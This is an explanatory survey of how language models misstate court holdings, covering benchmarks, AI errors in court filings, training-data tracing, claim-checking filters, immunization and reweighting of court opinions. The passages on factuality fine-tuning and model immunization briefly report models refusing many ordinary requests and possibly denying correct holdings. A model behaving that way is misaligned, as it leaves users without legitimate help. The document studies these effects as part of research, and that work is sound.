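TruthfulQA (Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, 2021) was an early test of imitative falsehoods. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and law is one of its 38 categories. The best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, as one would expect if they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly. The legal questions cover popular beliefs about what the law allows, not what courts held in particular cases.

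Dahl and colleagues ran the first systematic study of models' errors about case law. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts and wrote 14 kinds of question, from who wrote the opinion to what the court held. In the paper's April 2024 version, error rates on questions with a checkable answer ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models date from 2023, so these results are out of date.

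Dahl and colleagues had no answer key for holdings, so they asked each model for a case's central holding twice and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. In their January 2024 preprint, they did not test GPT-4 and reported an error rate of at least 75% on this task. In the April version, they added GPT-4 and lowered the figure to 63%, although their table shows that GPT-4's two answers contradicted each other for 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals court cases and 77% of trial court cases.

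These figures are minimums, because a model passes the test if it gives the same wrong holding twice, and it often would when the error is imitated. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers about holdings against the legal database Westlaw and found 42 (14%) correct. The 300 may not be representative, but the result suggests that the models' true error rate was well above the minimum.

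Models made fewer errors on prominent cases. Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court decisions by how central they are in the citation network, and for three of the four models, errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile. Models did best on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest ones.

Most of the models often accepted false premises. When Dahl and colleagues asked for the year in which a Supreme Court decision was overruled, although it never had been, GPT-4 gave a year 53% of the time, GPT-3.5 82% and Google's PaLM 2 every time. Llama 2 almost never did, but its answers did not necessarily reflect knowledge of the cases, since on a similar question about dissents it often denied that the case or the judge existed. GPT-4 was the most accurate model overall but had a larger calibration error (0.19) than GPT-3.5 (0.10) or PaLM 2 (0.06), so its mistakes were more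 likely to mislead.

Newer studies show uneven improvement. Demir used CaseHOLD, a test built from court opinions in which a judge cites a case and states its holding in brackets. The test hides the holding and offers five to choose from, four of them from other cases. In one variant with 406 questions, the models were given only the citation, so they had to rely on memory. Guessing would score 20%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 74.4%, GPT-6 Luna 53.0%, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 50.0% and the older GPT-4o-mini 34.7%. The first three are cheaper 2026 models, and the same companies' flagship models may do better.

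CaseHOLD doesn't test for misstated holdings directly. Its wrong options describe other cases, so a model that has learned a misstated holding from the web can't pick it as an answer. The answer key is also whatever the citing judge wrote, which can be a misstatement too, as the California order on painstaking specificity shows. The full test does measure how often models pick a wrong holding when the true one is missing. When Demir replaced the true holding with one from another case and added a "none" option, the six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38 to 86% of those questions.

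*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) covers 189 essay answers from three models released between early 2024 and April 2025. A law school graduate checked every mention of a statute or precedent and found that 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%) were false, compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of statutes (14.8%). A false mention could be a wrong case number or a quotation that contradicted the real decision, so the figure for precedents includes both invented cases and misdescribed real ones.

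A drop in invented cases is also weak evidence that models misdescribe fewer real ones. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting prompts. The share of made-up or mismatched citations fell from about 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.2% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. A real case with the right name and citation counted as correct even if the model misstated its holding.

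### Errors that reach the courts

Misdescribed cases also turn up in court filings. According to Demir, Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* held 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters (42%), someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Some of these authorities may be statutes, so the number of matters with misdescribed decisions could be lower. One matter can also contain several kinds of error. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten fabricated case-law items, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation.

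The filings can't show why the model went wrong. In most entries from January 2026, Charlotin lists the AI tool only as "implied". Social Science Space likewise reports that no particular model was named in most incidents between May 2023 and mid-December 2025. Without the model's name, nobody can retest it or examine its training data.

The prompt is usually missing as well. About 60% of the American entries involve people representing themselves, according to the UNC Law Library, and some of them may have asked for a case to support a rule they already believed in. Other users may have used a tool that searches for documents, which can introduce its own errors. The person who signed the filing could also have misread a correct answer, since lawyers overstated holdings before chatbots existed. Nobody counts the AI-assisted filings that describe their cases correctly, so the database can't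 provide an error rate.

### Matching the model's errors to the web's

A controlled test can help trace a model's errors to misstatements on the web. Suppose researchers choose several hundred cases that each have a common misstatement online. For each case, they offer a model the true holding and three false ones, including the common misstatement, and the model gets 40 cases wrong. A model that had never seen the web pages and found the three false holdings equally plausible would pick the misstatement in about a third of its errors, or roughly 13 out of 40.

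Suppose the model picks the web's version 30 of 40 times. The standard deviation is √(40 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 3, so 30 is more than five standard deviations above the number expected by chance. A model that chose at random among the false holdings would match the web's version at least 30 times in only about one of 12 million such tests, so 30 matches suggest that the model is imitating the web. Even 19 or more matches would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

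The 40 wrong answers must come from 40 different cases. A model that has invented a holding for *Sprint* may repeat it every time, and the invented holding has a one in three chance of matching the web's version. If we asked about *Sprint* 40 times and got 30 matches, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to 30. The test works for a group of cases but can't show where the error about any single case came from.

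The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption of equal plausibility. If the web's version is naturally more appealing, and an uninformed model would choose it half the time, the chance of 30 or more matches rises to about one in 900. If an uninformed model would choose it 70% of the time, the expected number of matches is 28, so 30 would not be meaningful evidence.

Researchers can attach the same options to invented cases with similar facts and measure how often a model picks each one when it can't have learned the holding. This works poorly for *Schenck*, because a model would recognise the theatre slogan under any case name.

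### When people and models misread the same opinion

Even a strong match between a model's error and one on the web may not be caused by the web, because a difficult opinion can mislead people and models in the same way. The judge in *Sprint* wrote "painstaking specificity", and a blogger and a model could each independently mistake the phrase for the holding. Holmes's theatre line is the most memorable sentence in *Schenck*, so a model trained on the opinion alone might report it as the rule. Invented cases don't control for this, since they have no opinion to misread.

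A reading test can help show whether a model misstates a holding because the opinion is difficult. Researchers give the model the full opinion with the names and citations changed, and ask what the court held. These changes shouldn't make the task much harder. When Demir made them to the passages in CaseHOLD, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. If the model states the holding correctly from the disguised opinion but gives the web's version from memory, the opinion's difficulty is a less likely explanation for the error. Law students who haven't seen the case could take the same test.

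The exposure ratio provides another check. If models copy the web, their errors should match the web's errors more often when a larger share of the web's statements about a case are wrong. But difficult opinions also lead to more wrong web pages, and that difficulty could explain the whole pattern, so researchers should compare cases whose opinions caused about the same number of errors in the reading test.

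Prominence can also distort the comparison, because famous cases attract both more misstatements and more copies of the opinion. Researchers can measure prominence directly in an open corpus. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) counted how often names appeared in Dolma, the 11-terabyte corpus behind the open OLMo models, and combined the counts for different names of the same person or place. For a court decision, researchers would combine the counts for "*Schenck v. United States*", "*Schenck v. U.S.*" and "249 U.S. 47".

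He and colleagues also found that models generally recognised a fact more often when the more common name came first. For example, an OLMo model with 13 billion parameters recognised that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego. The questions "What did *Schenck* hold?" and "Which case held this?" may therefore get different results, so researchers should use the same form for every case they compare.

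The strongest of these controls compares models trained before and after a misstatement spread. The opinion stays the same, so its difficulty can't explain a change in the answers. Suppose an older model gives the web's version of the holding in 10% of its answers and a newer model gives it in 35%. For similar cases whose web coverage did not change, the older model gives a particular false holding in 10% of its answers and the newer one in 15%. Subtracting the second increase from the first leaves 20 percentage points that the spread of the error might explain. Suitable cases would be hard to find, because someone has to know when the misstatement spread and whether each model's training data ended before or after that. New models also differ from old ones in many other ways, so one pair of models would not be enough.

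### Searching the training data

With an open model, researchers can look for the pages that caused an error. *TRAK* (2023) defines this task, called fact tracing, as identifying the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. It is one use of training-data attribution, which links a model's behaviour to its training data. The methods either search that data for matching text or try to estimate which examples caused the output.

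*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of an OLMo model's training data for text that matches an answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds, and the training data for the 32-billion-parameter version contains 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool first finds the longest runs of words in the answer that appear word for word in the training data, with no run crossing the end of a sentence. It keeps the runs made up of the least common words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For each run it keeps, it fetches up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more, and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer.

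If OLMo misstated *Schenck*, the tool might highlight "shouting fire in a crowded theater". Thousands of training documents could contain the phrase, but the tool would show only ten. Researchers would still need the exposure ratio to know how often the corpus misstates the case.

A match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, as Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn. OLMoTrace also has trouble with reworded text, as any exact search does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports this problem for computer code. After the researchers renamed variables and other identifiers, OLMoTrace was much worse than another method at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens, though it was better with passages of 7 tokens. A content farm that rewords a law firm's post would probably hide the connection in the same way.

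Text that matches the training data may also fall outside the part of an answer that states the holding. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found 86% of the matching text in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The decisions were presumably short, which may explain much of the difference. A holding is also short, so a one-sentence misstatement might have no match even if the model learned it from the web.

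Influence functions try to estimate cause. They calculate how the model's loss on an answer (its penalty for predicting that text badly) would change if one training document counted slightly more:

influence = −∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

Here L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient, which lists how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. H is a matrix describing how the gradient changes as the parameters change. A negative result means giving the document more weight would make the answer more probable. In principle, this calculation can identify a reworded source that shares no phrase with the answer.

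The method requires an enormous amount of computation because every document has its own gradient, with an entry for each of the model's billions of parameters. In 2025, Liu, Blanton and colleagues considered it intractable for trillions of training tokens. The scores would also be hard to use for *Schenck*. Thousands of pages repeat the same slogan, and removing one would change almost nothing, so each page would have a tiny score. Researchers would need to estimate the effect of the whole group.

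Smaller experiments are more practical. In the fact-tracing test that *TRAK* uses, researchers train an existing model further on a known set of abstracts and identify the facts it gets right only after that training. They can then check whether an attribution method points to the abstracts that contain those facts. The same design would work for law, using a set of blog posts in which a few holdings are misstated.

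Outsiders can't use any of these methods to trace an error in a closed model, because the methods require the model's training data, and influence functions also require its parameters. A developer could run a search like OLMoTrace on its own corpus. Everyone else has to search an open corpus such as Dolma and assume that the closed model's corpus is similar. That assumption may be reasonable for a slogan as common as the theatre line, but the few pages that misdescribe *Sprint* could easily be in one corpus and missing from the other.

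## Removing misstated holdings from training data

Developers can try to remove misstated holdings from the corpus before training instead of tracing errors afterward. They already discard most of what they crawl. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) started with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and had 200 billion left after basic cleaning and removing duplicates. That work did not include checking what courts decided. Developers can remove duplicates, block sites, score pages for quality, or check each claim against the court's opinion, roughly from least to most expensive.

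### Removing duplicates

Deduplication finds repeated text, whether it is true or false. It works best on a post that a marketing company has sold to many law firms, because near-duplicate removal could reduce fifty copies to one. This is useful because Krestnikov's small models failed to discount errors that matched one another.

Deduplication misses most rewritten versions of an error. These may do more harm per page than the copies, because Slocum and colleagues found that varied wording made false beliefs deeper. Deduplication also removes extra copies of the court's opinion. If twenty bloggers have each reworded the same error and five sites host the opinion, the corpus could end up with twenty versions of the error and one copy of the opinion.

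### Blocking sites

A blocklist removes every page from the sites on it. This is practical for a few large essay sites or content farms, but not for small law firms' sites, because there are too many small sites to review by hand. Wettig and colleagues counted about 18,500 web domains with more than 1,000 documents each in their 200-billion-token corpus, and 14.7 million domains with fewer.

Blocking a site also deletes its correct statements. In the made-up figures from the sampling example, firm blogs supply 640 of every 1,000 statements about holdings (10% wrong), content farms 320 (20% wrong) and essay sites 40 (50% wrong). Blocking the essay sites lowers the overall error rate only from 14.8% to 13.3%. Blocking the content farms as well lowers it to 10%, but the two blocks together delete 276 correct statements to remove 84 wrong ones. For an obscure ruling, the deleted pages might include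 the only accurate summary.

### How quality filters score a page

A quality filter is a classifier that scores web pages so that developers can keep the best ones. Two well-known filters from 2024 are FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext. FineWeb-Edu's developers used a large model, Llama 3 70B, to rate pages for educational value, then trained a 110-million-parameter model to predict those ratings with less compute. DCLM-fasttext uses words and pairs of adjacent words to score text, and gives high scores to text that resembles a reference collection consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Wettig and colleagues used each filter to keep the top-scoring 30 billion of their 200 billion tokens, or 15%.

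Neither filter compares a page with the court's opinion. If someone changed "affirmed the convictions" to "reversed the convictions" in a clear, accurate summary of *Schenck*, both filters would probably give the page almost the same score, because it would still look educational and nearly all of its word pairs would be the same. DCLM-fasttext may even give higher scores to case summaries written by AI, right or wrong, because they resemble its reference text.

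Li and colleagues found that models favor formal text, so a filter that prefers polished writing could also keep the errors that models are most likely to learn. Some developers have instead used models to rate pages for factuality, but a page that describes nine cases correctly and one incorrectly would probably still get a good rating.

Wettig and colleagues also built WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, and used it to see which kinds of page each filter keeps. The tool sorts pages with small classifiers, which agreed with a much larger model on more than 90% of the pages where that model was confident. The table gives each category's share of the text.

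| Category | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and law (topic) | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News and posts by organisations | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Spam and advertising | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

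FineWeb-Edu kept about 11% of the text on crime and law, compared with 15% of all text. DCLM-fasttext kept about 16% of the text on crime and law. These figures are only a rough guide to how much legal commentary each kept, because the topic includes policing and leaves out business litigation.

DCLM-fasttext may keep more of a law firm's blog posts if they seem to come from an individual lawyer rather than the firm. WebOrganizer classifies a company's blog posts as an organisation's, and DCLM-fasttext kept about 3% of the text in that format. A post in a lawyer's own voice might be classified as a personal blog, a format in which DCLM-fasttext kept about 17% of the text. FineWeb-Edu kept about 11% of the text in each format. It also roughly halved the share of comment sections, which may include lawyers' corrections of bad articles. WebOrganizer has no format for court opinions, so these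 figures don't measure how many opinions either filter removes.

A quality filter can raise a model's test scores just by changing the mix of topics and formats in the training data. Wettig and colleagues copied the mix that the FineWeb-Edu filter had produced, but chose pages at random within each category, and trained models with about 1 billion parameters. The average score on nine tests was 51.6% without a quality filter, 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu and 53.8% with the copied mix. Copying the mix reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain, but only 35% of the gain from another filter, DCLM-fasttext.

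FineWeb-Edu's benefit seems to come mostly from favouring certain kinds of page rather than from finding the better pages of each kind. The tests covered general knowledge and common sense, not court holdings, but the result gives little reason to expect FineWeb-Edu to pick an accurate case summary over an inaccurate one. More of DCLM-fasttext's benefit comes from choosing among pages of the same kind. The researchers suggest that scoring individual pages might detect problems such as misspellings or factual errors, but they did not test whether either filter does.

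### Checking each claim against the opinion

Of these methods, only claim checking looks for misstatements directly. Suppose a blog reports that in *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* the Supreme Court held that each pay cheque restarts the deadline for a discrimination claim. A checker would handle the sentence in four steps.

1. Extract the case, *Ledbetter*, and the claim about it.
2. Find the opinion, and separate the majority's text from the dissent.
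3. Compare the claim with the majority opinion, and label it supported, contradicted or not addressed. Here the opinion contradicts the blog, because the rule about pay cheques came later, from Congress.
4. Keep the sentence if the opinion supports it and drop it if the opinion contradicts it. Claims that the opinion doesn't address need a separate policy.

Liu and colleagues tested the whole process on LePhantomCite, the set of legal excerpts mentioned earlier. Of its 1,300 short texts, 1,000 come from federal appeal briefs filed before chatbots were common, and the researchers planted errors in half of those. The other 300 are the model-written holdings from Dahl and colleagues' study, most of them wrong. The errors are of five types: citations to cases that don't exist, names that don't match the citation, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misdescribed holdings. The researchers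 ran five models as agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American opinions. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8.

| Checker | Misdescribed holdings found | Flags, of all types, that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.3% | 16.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51.1% | 21.1% |
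| Qwen3.6-27B | 48.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 12.0% |

GPT-5 found every citation to a case that didn't exist, so misdescribed holdings are harder to find. Several of these models are from 2025, and current ones may do better. But about a quarter of the citations in the set contained an error, and in a corpus with fewer errors, a smaller share of the flags would be correct.

Some of the wrong flags came from failing to find the opinion. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged 11%. A training filter that made the same mistake would delete accurate descriptions of obscure decisions, and there are few others to replace them. The filter should therefore keep a statement or set it aside if it can't find the opinion.

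Finding the case is harder still when a page doesn't name it. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) is a benchmark built from 6,294 claims about Supreme Court rulings, written in everyday language without case names. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged 68.4% of the test claims correctly from memory, but scored only 0.31 out of 1 for naming the right cases. Web search lowered both scores slightly, partly because it returned cases missing from the benchmark's approved list. Training a small search model on the benchmark's own claims raised its chance of ranking the right case first from about 45% to 64%. Most blog posts about a decision name it, so this weakness matters mainly for slogans repeated without the case name.

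Models are much better at comparing a claim with an opinion when they are given the right opinion. Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested this step alone in *When Citations Mislead?*, using a benchmark called PARCEL. It has 3,396 claims, nearly all written by a language model, about recent decisions of New York's highest court. Half of the claims contradict the opinion, a quarter are accurate, and a quarter add something that the opinion doesn't contain. Seven models labelled between 81% and 97% of the claims correctly. On average, they wrongly flagged 2.2% of the accurate claims, and accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims and 15.4% of the claims with additions.

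The results by type of error fit the coding scheme for web pages fairly well. The models correctly labelled 96% of claims that reversed a ruling and 97% of those that changed its conditions, but only 86% of those that swapped the majority with the dissent. The blog's mistake about *Ledbetter* could therefore be one of the harder errors to label, because the view it attributes to the Court is roughly the dissent's.

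Accepting unsupported claims is a particular problem for a training filter. Demir and Canbaz examined 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong, and found that models often relied on prior knowledge of the law. One claim described a case as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion cited only the statute's number, but most of the models used prior knowledge of what the statute covers and marked the claim as supported. That claim was legally correct, but a model that had learned a misstated holding from the web might accept the same error in the pages it was supposed to check. Using several different models would help, since all seven were wrong on only eight of the 27 claims.

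Neither benchmark has a separate category for a dictum presented as a holding. That error may be easy to miss because the dictum does appear in the opinion. For *Sprint*, a checker would find "painstaking specificity" in the judge's text and could wrongly mark the blog as correct. To catch the error, it would have to determine whether the outcome depended on the phrase, as a human coder would.

The checker also needs a citator, because an opinion can't show that it is out of date. CourtListener doesn't record whether a decision is still good law. CaseFacts includes overruled decisions, but it doesn't count a ruling as overruled if Congress, rather than the Court, overrode it, so it would label *Ledbetter*'s old deadline as current.

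*Is this Citation on Point?* reports that fourteen models caught 93 to 100% of errors in which the researchers had replaced the cited case with a different one. High scores on this easier test shouldn't reassure a developer much, because a blog that misstates *Schenck* usually cites the right case.

### How much a checker would remove

A checker's error rates determine how much false text it leaves and how much true text it deletes. Suppose a corpus has one million statements about holdings, of which 10% are false. The checker catches 80% of the false statements and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It removes 80,000 false statements and 90,000 true ones, so more than half of what it deletes is true. Of the 830,000 statements left, 20,000 (2.4%) are false.

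In general, if *q* is the false share at the start, *s* is the share of false statements caught and *f* is the share of true statements wrongly flagged, the false share afterwards is

*q*(1 − *s*) / (*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*))

At PARCEL's average rates for contradicted and accurate claims, the checker would delete 19,800 true statements, and only 0.5% of the statements it kept would be false. This estimate assumes that the checker always finds the court's opinion and that errors on real web pages are as easy to detect as those in the benchmark.

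The effect on a particular case can be large. If 60% of the statements about a decision are wrong, a checker with the original rates cuts that share to 25%. A model that always gives the most common version would then state the right holding instead of the wrong one.

But a checker that catches 80% of errors on average may catch far fewer about a particular case, because statements that repeat the same misstatement will mostly pass or fail together. Suppose the corpus has ten statements about *Sprint*, and six of them present the judge's phrase as the holding. If the checker passes all six and removes one of the four correct statements, the share of false statements rises from 60% to 67%. Developers should therefore measure the results for each case, or at least for each type of error.

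Developers should delete sentences rather than whole pages. If a page correctly states ten holdings, one per sentence, and the checker wrongly flags each with a 10% chance, independently of the others, it will flag at least one sentence on about 65% of such pages. Deleting only the flagged sentences keeps the rest, although the remaining paragraph may no longer make sense.

Checking every statement also takes a lot of compute. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt in LePhantomCite and reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of them. A developer could reduce the compute needed by checking only pages about law and grouping statements by case, so that the checker finds each opinion only once.

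### Does filtering for accuracy reduce false claims?

The closest experiment concerns fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and does not involve law. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers had three models with about 7 billion parameters write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. They split this text into single claims and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned the models on the models' own text with the unsupported claims removed. As a control, they fine-tuned copies on text with claims removed at random.

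The researchers tested the models on people, works and medical terms that were not in the fine-tuning text. Depending on the model and subject, accuracy filtering raised the share of supported claims by 7 to 20 percentage points over random deletion. In biographies by the model Mistral, for example, the share rose from 53.4% to 69.5%. All of the fine-tuning made the answers much shorter. After accuracy filtering, Mistral's biographies fell from 63 claims each to about 11, and the model refused more than a quarter of requests for one. Random deletion had similar side effects, so they don't explain the difference in accuracy.

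This is good evidence that filtering individual claims can make a model more accurate. It doesn't show that deleting false statements about *Schenck* stops a model from repeating them, because the test questions covered different subjects from the training text. The models apparently learned to avoid claims they were likely to get wrong. Pretraining also uses far more text, so even a good filter might leave enough copies of an error for a model to learn it.

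Filtering with the model's own internal representations worked better still in most comparisons and raised Mistral's score for biographies to 76.6%. The researchers trained probes on these representations and kept the claims that the probes classified as true. Such a probe would take much less work than looking up opinions, but it would probably miss a misstated holding that the model had already learned. When Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in a model, ordinary probes classified most of them as true.

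Even a perfect filter would remove only errors that come from the text. A model that has seen very little about a case can still invent a holding. *PretrainRL* (2026) attributes factual errors mainly to how models learn from an unbalanced corpus, where rare truths get a low probability, rather than to polluted data. This probably applies more to *Sprint* than to *Schenck*.

### Correcting or labelling the error

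A developer could replace a false statement with a correct one instead of deleting it, so that the corpus still covers the case. In the example with one million statements, the checker flags 170,000. If a model rewrites all of them correctly, 20,000 false statements remain, or 2% of the total. But if 5% of the rewrites are wrong, they add 8,500 false statements and the share rises to 2.9%, compared with 2.4% after deletion. Rewriting leaves a lower false share than deletion only if fewer than about 2.4% of the rewrites are wrong.

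Labelling keeps the false statement and marks it as false. A notice at the top of a document did little to stop models from learning plausible claims in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, so a label probably needs to include the correct answer.

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called model immunization. Developers fine-tune a model on false claims, each labeled false and paired with a correction, so that it learns to reject them. These examples make up 5 to 10% of the fine-tuning text, and the rest is true. A legal example might pair "*Schenck* banned shouting fire in a theatre" with an explanation that the Court upheld convictions over leaflets against the draft.

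The researchers tested the method on four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The training set mixed 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with 30,609 true question-and-answer pairs. The models' average score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The models also rejected 76.0% of 200 false claims that were not in the training set, up from 45.8%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by only half a point. But with one model, raising the share of false claims to 20% lowered that score by 3.2 points.

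These gains may overstate the effect of the false claims. The study compared the immunized models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on the true pairs alone, so the true pairs could account for some of the improvement. The rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that immunized models might refuse legitimate questions. A legal model might similarly deny correct holdings because they resemble misstated ones.

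Immunization would be most practical for famous errors, because someone has to identify each misstatement and write a correction. For errors about obscure cases, it would depend on the training carrying over to new claims. When the researchers immunized a model with only health claims, it rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. Transfer to law could be weaker. Raza and colleagues hope that models will learn the typical language of misinformation, such as emotional appeals and invented sources, but a law firm's blog can misstate a holding in calm, professional prose and cite a real case.

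## Giving court opinions more weight than secondary pages in training

A developer can keep all the training text and give some of it more weight, rather than filtering out doubtful pages. This preserves the only accurate summary of an obscure ruling even if it appears on a doubtful site. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes selection as a hard version of weighting, in which a rejected document gets a weight of zero. For holdings, the natural plan is to give a high weight to court opinions and a low one to the blogs, essays and content farms that describe them.

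### Three methods

Upsampling repeats trusted text in the training data so that the model has more chances to learn from it. For example, every court opinion might appear five times and every blog post once.

Loss weighting keeps one copy of each document but changes how strongly it affects the model's parameters. The developer minimises

L = Σ *w*(*s*ᵢ) ℓᵢ / Σ *w*(*s*ᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on document *i*, *s*ᵢ is the source of that document, and *w*(*s*ᵢ) is the weight of that source. With plain gradient descent, an opinion with a weight of 5 moves the parameters five times as far as it would with a weight of 1.

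Metadata conditioning attaches a label, usually the web address, to each document in the hope that the model will learn which labels go with reliable text and learn more from that text. The label doesn't favour any source by itself.

*Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) proves that upsampling (repeating documents) and loss weighting are equivalent when every update uses the whole dataset. Real training uses small random batches, and loss weighting then makes the updates noisier, because a rare document appears in few batches but has a large effect when it does. The paper found that models learn faster with upsampling when the mix is very uneven. Court opinions are a small part of any web corpus, so repeating them is probably the safer choice.

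Giving court opinions more weight also adds little to the total amount of training data. *MultiLegalPile* (2023) reports that only one in a thousand documents in mC4, a multilingual web corpus, contains legal text. Counting each of them five times would raise their share from 0.1% to about 0.5%.

A very high weight on court opinions might still make a model worse at other tasks. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics, without changing the text, raised the model's score on a maths test from 27.7% to 38.6% and on a general knowledge test from 31.4% to 32.3%. Larger weights continued to raise the maths score but eventually lowered the general knowledge score.

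### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has 300 false statements of a holding, 100 true ones in court opinions and 100 true ones elsewhere. If opinions have weight *w* and everything else has weight 1, the false statements' share of the total weight is 300 / (300 + 100*w* + 100).

| Weight of opinions | Weighted total | False share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 60% |
| 2 | 600 | 50% |
| 5 | 900 | 33% |
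| 10 | 1,400 | 21% |

Counting each court opinion five times therefore cuts the share of false statements from 60% to 33%. For a model that exactly matched the proportions in its training text, the probability of the misstatement would fall by the same amount.

The model's errors need not fall by the same amount. If there are only two possible completions and the model always outputs the more probable one, it is wrong every time at a weight of 1.9 and right every time at 2.1. Raising the weight from 2.1 to 10 then makes no difference to its answers. Wording also matters. If the false version is always worded as one slogan and the true version is split evenly among six wordings, as in the earlier example, the slogan is still the most probable completion at a weight of 5, with 33% against 11% for each true wording. Real models also don't simply match the proportions in their training text,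 as the maths experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* showed.

Extra weight may also do nothing below a certain threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of invented biographies and web text, then tested how many facts from the biographies the models could recall. Models with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10 to 30% of the text, but about 80% of the facts at 40%. Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters saw each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

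Gu and colleagues explain this as a limit on capacity. A small model lowers its loss most by learning the patterns of ordinary web text, and individual biographies become worth storing only when they are common enough. Larger models have lower thresholds, although the researchers saw the same kind of jump in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The biographies had no competing false versions, so the experiment shows when a model learns a fact, but not which of two conflicting versions it would learn. Still, counting the *Sprint* opinion five times in training may not help if the case remains too rare to learn.

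### How developers choose weights now

Developers already weight their data, but usually for reasons other than accuracy. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus whose builders trained a separate model on each source and gave more weight to the sources that produced better models. They aimed to repeat no text more than six times in a one-trillion-token run. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, in tests on 1-billion-parameter models, repeating higher-quality text worked better than simply filtering out the rest. A classifier scored the quality, and its score does not depend on what a court held.

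Some weighting rules could favour copied errors. *K2-V2* (2025) treated duplication as an indirect sign of quality. It gave web documents with 2 to 5 copies a weight of 3, rising to 10 for those with more than 1,000. Under that rule, a post that fifty law firms had bought and published would count five times, an opinion on four legal sites three times, and a lawyer's one-off correction once. This is better than keeping all fifty copies of the post, but worse for accuracy than keeping one copy of each document.

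Other methods set weights using the model's loss. The automatic version of Li, Zhang and colleagues' method gives a lower weight to categories of text that the model predicts poorly. If marketing posts were one category and court opinions another, the posts might well get the higher weight because they are repetitive. *ToReMi* (2025) also adjusts weights during training, using each document's topic and loss. Neither method uses information about whether a source is reliable.

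### Legal corpora built by source

Three training corpora built from chosen legal sources show what a list of trusted sources looks like in practice: *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022), *LexFiles* (Chalkidis, Garneau and colleagues, 2023), and *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025).

| Corpus | Size | Main contents | Commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of Law | About 256 GB from 35 sources | Opinions, court filings, agency decisions, laws, contracts | Reddit legal advice, about 60 casebooks, bar exam outlines |
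| LexFiles | About 19 billion tokens from 11 sources | Legislation, court decisions and contracts from six legal systems | None |
| KL3M | Over 132 million documents from 16 sources | Opinions, court filings, regulations, patents, company filings | Federal agency websites, a 1910 law dictionary |

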